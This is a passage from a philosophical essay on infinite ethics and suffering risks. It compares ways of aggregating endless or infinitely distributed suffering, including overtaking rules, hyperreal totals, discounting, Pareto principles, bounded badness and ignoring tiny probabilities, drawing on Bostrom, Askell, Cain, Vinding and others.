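If the insulation lets signals through at random, the two halves are only partly independent. Bostrom suggests there might then be, say, 1.78 experiences. There could also be less than one experience. Suppose a computer's parts follow the program only with a certain probability, but by luck they all give the right output on one run. The less reliable the parts are, the more this run is an accident that only looks like an execution of the program. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience would vanish at some exact level of unreliability, so he proposes that its quantity falls gradually as the parts become less reliable, perhaps to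 0.85 of an experience.

The pain in such a case would feel exactly as intense as before, and the sufferer would not be drowsy or less alert. There would be less pain only in the sense that one person's headache is less pain than two people's identical headaches. The number of sufferers $N$ in the additive formula could then be fractional, and a run that counted as 0.85 of an experience would add 85% of the usual suffering. Bostrom allows that it may instead be indeterminate whether the experience occurs, in which case the fraction would be a useful way to make the idea of a mind more precise.

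If fractions of an experience are possible, endless suffering could have a finite total, even if repeated suffering counts as much as new suffering. Suppose a looping mind runs on parts that become less reliable with every cycle but, by extraordinary luck, never produce a wrong output. If the quantity of experience halved each cycle (1, ½, ¼ and so on), the total would never exceed twice the amount in the first cycle, although every cycle would feel the same to the sufferer. If the quantity fell more slowly (1, ½, ⅓ and so on), the total would grow without limit.

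## Comparing one endless suffering with another

The additive formula gives every steady endless pain the same infinite total, so it can't rank a pain of 10 units a day above one of 1 unit a day. Adding a finite amount of suffering to the milder pain, such as a year of torture, doesn't change its total either.

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) calls the general problem "infinitarian paralysis". If the universe already contains infinite suffering and people can add or remove only a finite amount, nothing they do changes the total. Anyone who compared only totals would have to treat causing a holocaust and preventing one as morally equivalent.

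Endless suffering doesn't always have an infinite total, though. If a pain has a badness of 1 on the first day, 1/4 on the second and $1/n^2$ on day $n$, the running total never exceeds about 1.645. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, compares this series with one that starts at 2 and is 0 from then on. If the numbers are amounts of suffering, the additive formula still ranks the single bad day as worse than the endless pain. But the total stays finite only if the pain fades fast enough. If its badness is $1/n$ on day $n$, the total passes 10 after about 34 years and 100 after more than 10⁴³ days, and it grows without limit.

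### Running totals

Let A be 1 unit of suffering a day forever, B be 10 units a day forever, and C be 1,000 units a day for a million days (about 2,700 years) and then none. The plain sum is infinite for A and B and 1 billion for C, so by this measure A and B are equally bad and both are worse than C.

The overtaking rule compares running totals instead. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the amounts of suffering on day $k$ in two sequences, $x$ is worse than $y$ if there is some day $m$ such that

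$$
\sum_{k=1}^{n} (x_k - y_k) > 0 \quad \text{for every } n \ge m.
$$

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced this rule in the 1960s to compare economic plans with no end date, and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne later proposed a version for utilitarians. Under the rule, B is worse than A because its running total is larger from the first day. After a million days, C's total is 1 billion and A's is only 1 million, but C's then stops growing. A's total matches C's after a billion days, or 2.7 million years, and is larger from then on, so A is worse than C. B's total passes C's in a tenth of that time.

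The rule also counts finite additions. If a torture adds 5,000 units of suffering to A on the first day, the running total is 5,000 higher from then on, so A with the torture is worse than A alone. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) argue for judgements like this one in *Infinite Utilitarianism*. A world whose only suffering is one torture is worse than a world with no suffering. Adding the same endless suffering to both worlds does not change the difference between them, so it should not change their ranking. Lauwers and Vallentyne call this principle Zero Independence.

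But the overtaking rule gives no verdict when neither sequence takes a permanent lead. Askell discusses a case that, in terms of suffering, compares 1 unit every day with 2 units every other day:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
| Running total of 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | … |

The alternating pain has a higher running total than the steady pain after every odd day and an equal one after every even day. A related rule, catching-up, ranks the alternating pain as worse because its total never falls below the steady pain's. If we leave out the first day, the alternating pain becomes 0, 2, 0, 2 and its total never exceeds the steady pain's, so catching-up ranks the steady pain as worse. Askell finds it implausible that a single day should make such a difference.

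According to Askell, the economist William Zame proved that any strict ranking that is unaffected by swapping finitely many entries leaves almost all pairs of sequences unranked. Under the overtaking rule, for example, if chance determined each day's suffering in the same way for two immortals, they would go unranked because the higher running total would keep switching between them for ever. But if one of them suffered even slightly more on average, that person's total would almost certainly take the lead for good. Gaps in the ranking are therefore less of a problem when comparing a mild endless pain with a clearly worse one.

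A bigger limitation is that the rule ranks sequences without measuring them. It implies that B is worse than A, but not that B is ten times as bad. Bostrom points out that it therefore can't provide expected values. For example, the ranking alone can't determine whether a certainty of A is worse than an even chance of either B or no suffering.

### Averages and hyperreal numbers

The long-run average does provide a measure. It is 1 for A and 10 for B, so B is ten times as bad. For C it is 0, because a billion units spread over more and more days come to less and less per day.

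Bostrom calls this kind of average "value-density". It can be used even when suffering has no beginning, and so no first day from which to start a running total. In one of his examples, two immortals have always existed. The first one's days alternate between 3 and 2 units, and the second one's between 4 and 0. The averages are 2.5 and 2, so if the units are suffering, the first immortal is worse off.

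The drawback is that finite amounts of suffering don't affect the average. Adding a year of torture to A doesn't raise its average, and C gets the same score as a life without suffering. Even some infinite totals average to zero, such as the pain that fades as $1/n$. One could rank any endless suffering with an average above zero as worse than every finite amount, and use ordinary totals to compare finite cases. C would then rank as worse than no suffering, but adding a year of torture to A would still make no difference.

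Some sequences also have no long-run average. Suppose someone is in pain for one day, free of pain for two, in pain for four, free for eight, and so on. The share of days spent in pain so far swings forever between about two thirds and one third.

Hyperreal numbers come closest to rescuing the idea of a total. They extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones, and one way to write them is as endless lists of ordinary numbers. Bostrom suggests using the list of running totals:

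$$
\begin{aligned}
A &= (1, 2, 3, \dots) = \omega \\
B &= (10, 20, 30, \dots) = 10\,\omega \\
C &= (1{,}000,\ 2{,}000,\ \dots,\ 10^9,\ 10^9,\ \dots) = 10^9
\end{aligned}
$$

$\omega$ is an infinite number, larger than any ordinary number. Two lists represent the same number if they differ in only finitely many places, so C equals 1 billion. B is exactly ten times as bad as A, and A is worse than C. Adding a torture of 5,000 units to A raises it to $\omega + 5{,}000$.

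*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) develops this idea into a general theory of infinite sums and integrals. The theory suits the additive formula because the formula integrates suffering over time. The theory can also distinguish steady from growing pain. A pain that starts at 1 and increases by 1 every day totals $\omega(\omega+1)/2$, which is infinitely many times as large as B.

The alternating pain is still a problem. Its list of running totals, (2, 2, 4, 4, …), matches $\omega$ in every even place and is 1 higher in every odd place. The two numbers are equal if the places where they match form a set that a mathematical device called an ultrafilter designates as "large". Either the even places or the odd places must form a large set, but not both, and nothing about the pain itself favours either choice. The alternating pain totals $\omega$, the same as A, if the even places are large, and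 $\omega + 1$ if the odd places are.

*Evaluating the Infinite* deals with this by accepting only the claims that hold for every ultrafilter. The alternating pain is then at least as bad as A, but it is indeterminate whether it is worse. This indeterminacy seems minor, since it concerns 1 unit out of an infinite amount, and adding a torture to either sequence makes it worse by the same amount for every ultrafilter. For other sequences the uncertainty is infinite. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose terms could be the daily differences between two growing pains, is about $\omega/2$ for some ultrafilters and exactly $-\omega/2$ for others.

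### Discounting later suffering

Economists often avoid infinite totals by giving later events less weight. Suppose that each day counts for 0.01% less than the day before. The total for A is then

$$
1 + 0.9999 + 0.9999^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{0.0001} = 10{,}000.
$$

B's total is 100,000. C is a thousand times as bad as A while it lasts, and days after the millionth carry hardly any weight, so C's total is about 10 million. C is now the worst of the three and A the least bad.

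| Rule | A | B | C | Worst to least bad | Does adding a torture to A make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Infinite | Infinite | 1 billion | A and B equal, then C | No |
| Overtaking | No number | No number | No number | B, A, C | Yes |
| Long-run average | 1 | 10 | 0 | B, A, C | No |
| Hyperreal total | $\omega$ | $10\,\omega$ | 1 billion | B, A, C | Yes |
| Discounting at 0.01% a day | 10,000 | 100,000 | About 10 million | C, B, A | Yes, but less so the later it happens |

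The reversal depends on the discount rate. A and C come out equal at about one part in a billion per day, and A is worse at any lower positive rate. Anyone who compares them by discounting therefore needs a reason to choose a particular rate. Wanting to avoid infinities isn't enough, because every positive rate makes these totals finite.

Discounting also makes the distant future almost irrelevant. Even if A rose to 1,000 units a day after the millionth day and stayed there forever, C would still count as far worse, although C stops on the millionth day. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* describes a general result of this kind, in which discounting leads to a "dictatorship of the present" if each generation's wellbeing stays within fixed limits. Under such a dictatorship, changes after some date no longer matter.

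At a discount rate of 0.01% a day, a torture 19 years from now counts half as much as the same torture today. Askell quotes the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, who called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Bostrom notes that in an infinite universe, one would also have to discount for distance. Moving sufferers further away would then count as an improvement. Even with discounting, some totals might still be infinite, because a pain that grew by 0.02% a day would outpace the discount.

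### Why many lives are harder to compare than one

A, B and C could also describe people instead of days. In world A, infinitely many people suffer 1 unit each. In world B, the same people suffer 10 units each. In world C, a million of them suffer 1,000 units each and the rest don't suffer. These worlds are as easy to rank as the three sequences.

In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) explain why using the Sum of Differences, a principle that nearly all proposals in this field satisfy. It compares two outcomes by adding up the differences in value at each "location", which can be a day, a person or a position in space and time. It applies only if the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Between A and C, the difference is −999 for a million people and +1 for infinitely many others. The negative differences add up to −999 million and the positive ones to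 infinity, so the sum is infinite in any order and A is worse.

The same principle answers much of Bostrom's worry about paralysis. If an action affects only finitely many people in an infinite universe, it makes zero difference to everyone else, so we only need to compare the suffering of the people it affects.

The order of addition matters when the positive differences and the negative differences each add up to infinity. Between the alternating pain and the steady pain, the daily differences are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. Added in this order, their running total never exceeds 1. But taking two positive differences for every negative one makes the total grow without limit, and taking two negative differences for every positive one makes it fall without limit.

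Lauwers and Vallentyne point out that times, unlike people, have a natural order. The days of an endless life come one after another, and it would be perverse to add them up in any other sequence. One could list an infinite crowd of people by birth date, height or address, but the choice of order may change the result, and none of these orders seems morally special.

Bostrom illustrates this with a hotel that has infinitely many rooms and one guest in each. Suppose that guests are in pain in one out of every three rooms in the first case, and in two out of every three in the second. Counting room by room, the second case seems twice as bad. But both cases have infinitely many guests in pain and infinitely many who are comfortable, so the guests can turn one case into the other by swapping rooms. If the order of the rooms matters, swapping rooms could double the total suffering without changing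 anyone's pain.

### The sphere of suffering

Cain (1995), in *Infinite Utility*, describes a case in which adding up by person and adding up by time give opposite results. Infinitely many immortal people live at fixed places in an infinite universe, with only finitely many in any finite volume. A sphere one foot across appears among them and grows by a foot in diameter every year. Someone has to choose whether everyone inside the sphere suffers and everyone outside is happy, or the reverse.

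If the suffering is inside the sphere, each person is happy for a finite time at most, then suffers for ever once the sphere reaches them. If the suffering is outside, each person suffers for a finite time and is then happy for ever. For each person, it is obviously better to have the suffering outside.

At any given time, however, the sphere contains only finitely many people, while infinitely many are outside it. Considered moment by moment, it is better to have the suffering inside, because then only finitely many people suffer and infinitely many are happy. The overtaking rule gives the same ranking because it compares totals up to each date.

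Cain thinks the person-by-person verdict is clearly right, and it is hard to disagree, because with the suffering inside, every person faces an eternity of it. The conflict remains even if we ignore happiness, as the additive formula does. With the suffering inside, each person's suffering is infinite but the number suffering at any moment is finite, and in the other case the reverse is true.

The problem also arises without immortality or an infinite crowd, as another of Cain's examples shows. The world starts with one person, the population triples at the end of every month, and everyone lives for 80 years and one month. Under the first option, everyone has a headache for their first month only. Under the second, everyone is well for their first month and has a headache for the remaining 80 years, so each person has 960 months of pain instead of one. But newcomers always outnumber everyone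 else by at least two to one. Over the first four months, there are 27 person-months of headache under the first option and 13 under the second. The overtaking rule therefore ranks the first option as worse.

This result depends on population growth that never stops. If people stopped having children, there would be no new one-month headaches, while the 80-year headaches would continue and soon exceed them in total suffering. The overtaking rule goes wrong here because it only compares the suffering that has happened up to each date. It counts the newcomers' one-month headaches right away, but at every date most of the suffering from the 80-year headaches of people already alive is still to come.

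Another problem is that simultaneity depends on the observer. Cain uses this to build an example, which also works with suffering alone. In an endless sequence of pains, P, every pain has a badness of 1. Sequence Q is the same except that its first pain has a badness of ½. For one observer, the pains in P and Q occur in matching pairs, so P's total is always ½ higher. For another, Q starts one step earlier, so the totals after P's first pain are 1 for P and 1½ for Q, and Q's total stays higher for ever. The overtaking rule therefore ranks P as worse for the first observer and Q as worse for the second. This can't happen within a single life, where the order of events is the same for every observer.

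### Pareto against indifference to who suffers

The sphere example suggests that how each person fares matters more than what happens at each moment. The most basic requirement for comparing worlds person by person is the Pareto principle. If two worlds contain the same people, and some of them are worse off in one world while nobody is better off there, that world is worse.

Another attractive principle is that it doesn't matter who suffers. If one can pair everyone in one world with someone in another so that both members of each pair suffer equally, the worlds are equally bad. The additive formula satisfies this principle because it gives everyone's suffering the same weight.

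With infinitely many people, the two principles contradict each other. *Infinity in ethics* (Vallentyne, 2001) gives an example that uses a sequence of times, but it works just as well with people. Suppose the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the first world, all the even-numbered people are in pain. In the second, person 1 and all the even-numbered people are in pain. The second world is worse according to Pareto, because person 1 is worse off and nobody is better off. But we can pair persons 2, 4, 6 and so on in the first world with persons 1, 2, 4 and so on in the second. We can then pair the painless people 1, 3, 5 and so on in the first with 3, 5, 7 and so on in the second. Everyone now has a partner who suffers equally, so the worlds should be equally bad according to the other principle.

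This conflict can't arise in a finite world, because an extra sufferer changes the count. In an infinite world, one of the principles must be dropped or weakened. Without Pareto, adding a victim, or even infinitely many, could leave a world no worse. Most writers on the subject therefore keep Pareto and weaken indifference, for instance by requiring it only for swaps among finitely many people.

The weaker principle is consistent with Pareto, but there is another obstacle if the ranking must cover every pair of worlds. As Askell reports, Zame and Luc Lauwers showed, for sequences of generations, that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that responds to every improvement and is indifferent to finite swaps. Such rankings exist only if one assumes something like the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without showing how to construct them.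 Ultrafilters are objects of this kind, so cleverer mathematics probably could not remove the arbitrariness of the hyperreal approach.

One could also treat experiences as the basic units, regardless of who has them or where they occur. This is close in spirit to the additive formula. But Askell argues that this view would let us rank almost no infinite world as strictly better or worse than another.

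### Proposals for infinitely many sufferers

Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed in 1997 to use the natural order of space and time. Under their rule, one world is worse than another if, as any finite region grows, the total suffering inside it eventually becomes greater in the first world and stays greater however far the region expands. Hayden Wilkinson has developed a similar approach and argues that the right locations for value are positions in space and time rather than people. Such rules agree with common sense in many cases. For example, a world where three in four people suffer on each of infinitely many islands is worse than a world where one in four do.

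The rule conflicts with Pareto, as Askell shows with three infinite groups of people. In one world, groups Y and Z are miserable and group X is happy. In another, only Z is miserable. The second world is better for everyone in Y and worse for nobody, so Pareto ranks it as better. But suppose that each island in the first world has three people from X and one from Y or Z, while each island in the second has three people from Z and one from X or Y. Then one islander in four is miserable in the first world and three in four are in the second. Growing regions always contain more misery in the second world, so the rule ranks it as worse.

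Askell considers this a convincing refutation. A defender could reply that the example works only if people move between islands, and that an observer who toured both worlds would find the second far more miserable. But it is hard to explain to the people in group Y why they should stay miserable so that the islands look better.

The sphere of suffering causes a different problem. A region that expands faster than the sphere takes in mostly people the sphere hasn't reached, while a slower one contains only people inside it. A version of the rule by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius requires all such regions to give the same ranking, so it can't settle a choice that seems easy.

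Bostrom's version of the hyperreal approach also uses a growing region, centred on the person making the decision. The suffering inside the region at each step becomes the next entry in the list. Unlike Vallentyne and Kagan's ranking, this produces a number that can be multiplied by probabilities. Bostrom considers it the most powerful of the changes to adding up value that he examines. But it depends on an arbitrary ultrafilter, and once someone has chosen one, rearranging infinitely many people can make a world better or worse without affecting any of them.

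Askell keeps Pareto and accepts that a great many infinite worlds can't be compared. Besides Pareto and transitivity, her argument assumes that a ranking can't depend on which particular individuals are involved, and that for any pair of worlds there is another pair exactly like it with different people in it. Suppose that one islander in four suffers in world F and three in four suffer in world M, and that the two worlds have no inhabitants in common. M seems clearly worse. But imagine a world F* that looks exactly like F and contains the people of M, and a world M* that looks exactly like M and contains the people of F. Because each world has infinitely many sufferers and infinitely many others, we can arrange things so that everyone who suffers in M also suffers in F*, along with infinitely many more. We can likewise arrange that everyone who suffers in M* also suffers in F, again along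 with infinitely many more. If M is at least as bad as F, it follows that:

1. F* is worse than M, by Pareto.
2. M is at least as bad as F, by assumption.
3. F is worse than M*, by Pareto.
4. M* is at least as bad as F*, because these worlds are related exactly as M and F are.

F* would then be worse than itself, which is impossible. A similar argument shows that F is not at least as bad as M. So neither world is worse than the other, and they are not equally bad.

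This is a major problem for anyone comparing s-risks. Even if nearly everyone suffers in one infinite future and hardly anyone does in another, the two may be incomparable simply because different people live in them. Askell acknowledges how serious the problem is and argues that it creates serious puzzles for both consequentialists and their opponents. However, the argument works only if the levels of suffering in the two worlds overlap. If everyone in one world suffers 10 units and everyone in the other suffers 1, no rearrangement can make anyone at 1 worse off than someone at 10, so the argument doesn't prevent us from ranking the first world as worse.

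Neither Pareto alone nor the Sum of Differences can establish that ranking when the worlds have no people in common. The Sum of Differences assigns people a value of 0 in any world where they don't exist. The differences are then +10 for infinitely many people and −1 for infinitely many others, so their sum depends on the order in which they are added. Tarsney and Wilkinson use cases like this, where a choice affects who will exist, as examples of options that may be incomparable. Such cases are probably common, because almost anything that changes the long-term future also changes who lives in it.

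Uncertainty adds another conflict. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) describe two teams, each with infinitely many people in larger and larger groups. Group $n$ of each team has $2^{n^2}$ members, so the groups have 2, 16, 512 members and so on. Their example is about winning cake, but it can be about an hour of pain instead. In both options, someone flips a coin until it lands heads:

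| First heads on flip | Option 1: the group with that number suffers, in one team picked by another coin | Option 2: the group before it suffers, in both teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 people | Nobody |
| 2 | 16 people | 2 + 2 = 4 people |
| 3 | 512 people | 16 + 16 = 32 people |

Each person has the same chance of suffering in both options. Someone in group 1, for example, has a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance in option 1 and a ¼ chance in option 2. If the options are equally good for every person, they should be equally good overall. But more people suffer in option 1 however the coins land, so it should be worse.

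The conflict requires infinitely many people who might suffer, but not infinite suffering, because only finitely many people suffer in any outcome. Hong and Russell compare their argument to Cain's sphere of suffering, with possible outcomes in place of times. They show that the conflict also affects many theories that don't simply add up wellbeing or maximise expected value, and they consider every consistent way to resolve it quite radical.

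## Weighing a small chance of endless suffering against finite suffering

Suppose one course of action would certainly cause 10³⁰ units of suffering, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving someone a mild toothache that never ends. In the additive formula, the endless toothache has an infinite total. Infinity multiplied by one in a trillion is still infinity, so the second course has infinite expected suffering and the first only 10³⁰ units. In general, if endless suffering has probability $p$ and the total is otherwise a finite amount $F$, expected suffering is

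$$
p \times \infty + (1-p) \times F = \infty \quad \text{for every } p > 0.
$$

Finite s-risks, however large, then seem not to matter next to the slightest chance of an endless one.

In *Suffering, Infinity, and Universe Anti-Natalism*, Vinding points out that even someone convinced that nothing infinite exists can avoid this only by giving infinite suffering a probability of zero, or one smaller than any positive real number. He thinks this is hard to defend, citing Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving any claim about the world a probability of exactly zero.

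### Why nearly all options tie

The same arithmetic makes a large chance of endless suffering equal to a small one:

| Option | Chance of endless suffering | Certain finite suffering | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in a million | None | Infinite |
| 2 | One in a trillion | None | Infinite |
| 3 | One in a trillion | 10³⁰ units | Infinite |
| 4 | Zero | 10³⁰ units | 10³⁰ units |

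Options 1 and 2 tie, although endless suffering is a million times as likely under option 1. Option 3 ties with them despite its 10³⁰ extra units. Only option 4 ranks better, because it has no chance of endless suffering.

But real options are never like option 4. Vinding observes that even how you make your coffee tomorrow has some chance, however absurd, of affecting an infinite amount of suffering. If every option has such a chance, every option has infinite expected suffering. Comparing expected suffering then gives no reason to make endless suffering less likely, even though it seemed to make endless suffering all-important.

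### When happiness counts as well

For people who weigh suffering against happiness, there may be no expected value to compare. If an action has a 2% chance of leading to endless happiness and a 1% chance of leading to endless suffering, its expected value is

$$
0.02 \times \infty - 0.01 \times \infty = \infty - \infty,
$$

which is undefined. Raising the chance of endless happiness to 90% doesn't help, and neither does cutting the chance of endless suffering to one in a trillion.

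People who count only suffering never have to subtract one infinity from another, so their expected totals are always defined. But nearly all of those totals are infinite, so nearly all options count as equally bad. Lexical views have the same problem with extreme suffering, since any chance of endless agony makes the expected amount of extreme suffering infinite.

However, an endless future need not contain endless suffering. Vinding mentions a civilisation that lasts for ever but abolishes suffering after a finite time, as the philosopher David Pearce has proposed. Someone who counts happiness as well as suffering would consider this future infinitely good, while someone who counts only suffering would give it a finite total. But if there is any chance that suffering returns and never stops, the expected value is undefined for the first person and expected suffering is infinite for the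 second.

### Leaving out what we cannot predictably change

Infinite suffering that we can't influence is the easiest case. Vinding imagines an Earth whose infinite past contained infinitely many holocausts and whose future will last only a hundred years, which could be peaceful or terrible. Its inhabitants would hardly be mistaken to ignore the past and try to prevent the next holocaust. He thinks the same reasoning applies to suffering that is too far away for us to affect.

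Tarsney and Wilkinson extend this idea to uncertain outcomes. The Sum of Differences, which compares two known outcomes, adds up the differences at each person or place. Their extension uses differences in probability:

$$
\sum_{v,\,l} v \times \left[P_1(v \text{ at } l) - P_2(v \text{ at } l)\right]
$$

Here $l$ is a possible person or place, $v$ is an amount of suffering there, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities of that amount under options 1 and 2. If the sum is positive no matter the order in which one adds the terms, option 1 is worse.

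Suppose infinitely many distant beings each have a one-in-ten chance of an hour's pain under both options. Option 1 also leaves three patients here in pain for an hour, while option 2 leaves only two of them in pain. Total expected suffering is infinite under both options, but they can still be compared one being at a time. Each distant being's expected suffering is the same under both, and one patient suffers an hour more under option 1, so option 1 is worse.

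This works even if our choice affects the distant beings. One of them might suffer under option 1 if a coin lands heads, and under option 2 if it lands tails. The choice may matter a great deal to that being, but the chance of suffering is one half under both options, so the terms cancel.

The coin matters because our actions may have endless effects that nobody can predict. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that if random fluctuations produce conscious brains forever, tiny changes in gravity today might alter which brains appear. We have no evidence that one choice leads to more pain in those brains than another, so their rule lets us ignore these effects. The same goes for the coffee, as long as a strong cup is no more likely than a weak one to cause endless suffering.

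They conclude that, to a good approximation, we can reason as if the finite part of the universe we can affect were all that existed. This convincingly answers the worry that finite efforts are pointless in an infinite universe, but it doesn't help when a choice predictably changes the probability of endless suffering. For example, our descendants might learn to create new universes or to perform infinitely many computations in a finite time. Anything that changes humanity's chances of surviving, or its future values, may slightly change the probability that they do so.

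Such cases can be easier to judge for people who count only suffering. Suppose an action raises the chance that a certain infinite population will exist from 50% to 51%, and that infinitely many of its members would be happy and infinitely many miserable. If happiness also counts, the sum has infinitely many positive and infinitely many negative terms, and the result depends on the order in which they are added. If only suffering counts, the happy people contribute nothing, the remaining terms all have the same sign, and the action is clearly worse than not acting.

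### Comparing the chances of endless suffering first

One way to break the ties is to compare the probabilities of endless suffering first and consider finite suffering only when those probabilities are equal. In the table above, option 1 would then be the worst, followed by options 3, 2 and 4.

This is too crude if some endless pains are worse than others. Hyperreal totals can take both probability and severity into account. They assign the infinite value $\omega$ to a pain of 1 unit a day that lasts forever, so a one-in-a-million chance of that pain has an expected value of $10^{-6}\,\omega$. A one-in-two-million chance of an endless pain of 10 units a day comes to $5 \times 10^{-6}\,\omega$, so it is five times as bad, although half as likely. Option 3 comes to $10^{-12}\,\omega + 10^{30}$, which is slightly worse than option 2, as it should be.

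Even the smallest reduction in the chance of a given endless pain outweighs any finite amount of suffering. This is fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough outcome outweighs any certain modest one. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a future society that has reached the limits of technology and is almost sure that infinite value is unattainable. It can create a finite utopia or research ways of achieving infinite value. If its members care about infinite value above all, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research, even as they become increasingly certain that it will fail. A society determined to rule out endless suffering could likewise neglect vast amounts of finite suffering.

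In our own situation, the same actions might be best for both finite and infinite outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a flourishing civilisation would be well placed to achieve infinite value if that is possible, so helping our descendants to flourish may be the best policy for both. But the reasons for acting would still be odd, since the main reason to avoid smoking might be that you could live long enough for someone to give you infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would hardly matter. For people who count only suffering, the same actions are also less likely to be best for both, because a civilisation capable of creating infinite happiness might also be capable of creating infinite suffering.

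There may also be no largest infinity to compare. In set theory, the infinity of the counting numbers, written ℵ₀, is smaller than the next one, ℵ₁, and so on without end. Suppose action A would certainly prevent ℵ₀ units of suffering, while B has a tiny chance of preventing ℵ₁. B seems better, but if A also has an even tinier chance of preventing ℵ₂, A seems better again. Tomasik (2014), in *Should We Believe in Infinity?*, suggests ending this "arms race" by comparing all actions at one fixed size of infinity. He doesn't say which size to use, but thinks we should choose the mathematics that best fits our ethical intuitions. He thinks hyperreals do better here than set theory's infinite sizes because adding another victim makes a hyperreal total larger.

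### Preventing new universes

Vinding considers two ways people might predictably affect infinite suffering, and thinks a civilisation that lasts for ever is much the less likely. He argues that if there is some chance of extinction every year, extinction becomes practically certain in the long run. This doesn't always follow, because the yearly risk could shrink fast enough to leave a real chance of survival. If it were 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving for ever would be one half. The physical limits on energy are a better reason to doubt that a civilisation could last for ever.

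The other way is to create new universes or influence how many come into existence. This depends on debatable physics, but Vinding thinks it is significantly more likely than any other known way of affecting infinite suffering. A single new universe might contain infinitely more suffering than the whole future of our civilisation. He therefore defends "universe anti-natalism", the position that we should create as few universes as possible, and thinks this could be the most important cause.

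Vinding argues that creating a universe full of suffering is just as bad whether or not an identical one already exists, since it is the same act with the same result. This is his reply to the objection that if infinitely many such universes already exist, another makes no difference to the total. The argument is persuasive, and the difference-based rule leads to the same conclusion because it counts only the beings that the act adds.

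It is harder to know which actions reduce the number of universes. A surviving civilisation might create universes, or it might prevent some that would otherwise arise naturally, so Vinding doubts that human extinction would be best even for people who care only about reducing suffering. He concludes that anyone who acts on expected value and focuses on suffering should give the highest priority to finding out which actions reduce infinite suffering.

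But he doesn't think anyone should follow expected value alone. He treats it as one useful tool among several, and suggests imagining a moral parliament in which it holds, say, 40% of the seats, so that other views could outvote its fanatical conclusions. The 40% is arbitrary, though, and someone still has to decide which views hold the other seats.

### If our copies act as we do

Tomasik gives another reason why ordinary efforts may still matter in an infinite universe. If the universe contains infinitely many exact copies of each of us, they make the same choices we do, so when a campaign on Earth wins more humane slaughter for farmed animals, infinitely many identical campaigns succeed too.

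On this view, everything we do makes an infinite difference. Our actions may even affect a nonzero share of all suffering, because our copies should appear at a steady rate in larger and larger regions. If one action prevents 5 units of suffering here and another prevents 2, the first still prevents 2.5 times as much across all the copies, so comparisons between finite s-risks would still hold in an infinite universe.

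This requires a decision theory on which our copies' choices count as consequences of our own, even though we don't cause them. *On infinite ethics* points out that such theories also count what the copies give up. If you give up a holiday to pay for a life-saving donation, you save infinitely many lives but also sacrifice infinitely many holidays. Having copies also doesn't change how endless and finite suffering compare within one region. If every copy runs a one-in-a-trillion risk of causing endless suffering, the expected suffering per copy is infinite, and preventing any finite amount per copy still seems trivial by comparison.

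Tomasik would leave many of these puzzles to future generations. He thinks it is more practical for now to steer advanced AI in a better direction than to work out the details of infinite set theory, partly because that AI could study the questions further.

### A limit on how bad things can be

Another repair is to put a limit on how bad any amount of suffering can be. Say that the worst possible outcome has a badness of 1, and that a total of $S$ units has a badness of

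$$
b(S) = \frac{S}{S + 10^{20}}.
$$

Then 10²⁰ units have a badness of ½, and endless suffering has a badness of 1. A one-in-a-million chance of endless suffering has an expected badness of 0.000001, and a one-in-a-trillion chance has one-millionth of that. A certain catastrophe of 10²⁰ units is 500,000 times as bad as the one-in-a-million chance. Because all expected values are finite, finite s-risks affect the comparison again.

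But the largest finite s-risks now count as almost equally bad, as they did with a ceiling on each kind of pain. The badness of 10²⁴ units of suffering is about 0.9999, and that of 10³⁰ units is almost exactly 1. A certainty of the smaller catastrophe therefore ranks as worse than a 99.98% chance of the larger one, which has an expected badness of only about 0.9998. To gain a 0.02% chance of avoiding all the suffering, one would have to accept almost a million times as much expected suffering. Beckstead and Thomas find such extreme risk-seeking especially implausible. They are also particularly sceptical of limits on badness, since additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

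A limit also makes our decisions depend on unrelated suffering elsewhere. If infinitely many beings already suffer in distant galaxies, the universe has reached the limit, and nothing we do can make it better or worse, unless the limit applies only to suffering we can affect.

Uncertain suffering far away raises a similar problem. Suppose there is a small chance $p$ that $n$ beings will suffer in a galaxy we can't reach. One option adds $n$ sufferers here with a probability a trillion times smaller than $p$. The other adds a trillion times as many sufferers here with probability $p$, in exactly those cases where the distant beings suffer. The second option seems obviously worse. But Beckstead and Thomas use an example about good lives, which works the same way for suffering, to show that a view with a limit sometimes implies that it isn't. The distant suffering may already bring the total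 badness so close to the limit that the sufferers here add hardly anything.

Views that put a limit on total badness can still favor long shots. Imagine historians who are almost certain that the past was so terrible that total badness is already near the limit, though there is a slight chance that someone faked the records. One policy would spare everyone alive some suffering if the records are genuine. Another would spare only a few people, and only if the records are fake. The second policy could rank higher, because if the records are genuine, no policy can change total badness much. This example reverses Beckstead and Thomas's case of a utopia with a supposedly happy past.

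### Ignoring very small probabilities

Vinding prefers to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. He argues that our ability to compare probabilities breaks down at a fine enough scale, just as most physical theories break down outside a certain range. We also have some doubt about whether it makes sense to put numbers on our beliefs. He thinks we can generally ignore a claim if it seems less likely than the possibility that this whole method is mistaken.

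Bostrom disagrees in a passage that Vinding quotes. He says common sense lets us ignore a possibility only when its probability times its value is small, and this product is never small when the value is infinite. He also thinks it would be almost miraculous if the chances of infinitely good and infinitely bad effects cancelled out exactly, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". Vinding answers that infinite value is at stake in every action, so Bostrom's test could never let us ignore anything. He argues that we would have to compare the probabilities between two actions, and a difference in the nineteenth decimal place is far too small for us to judge.

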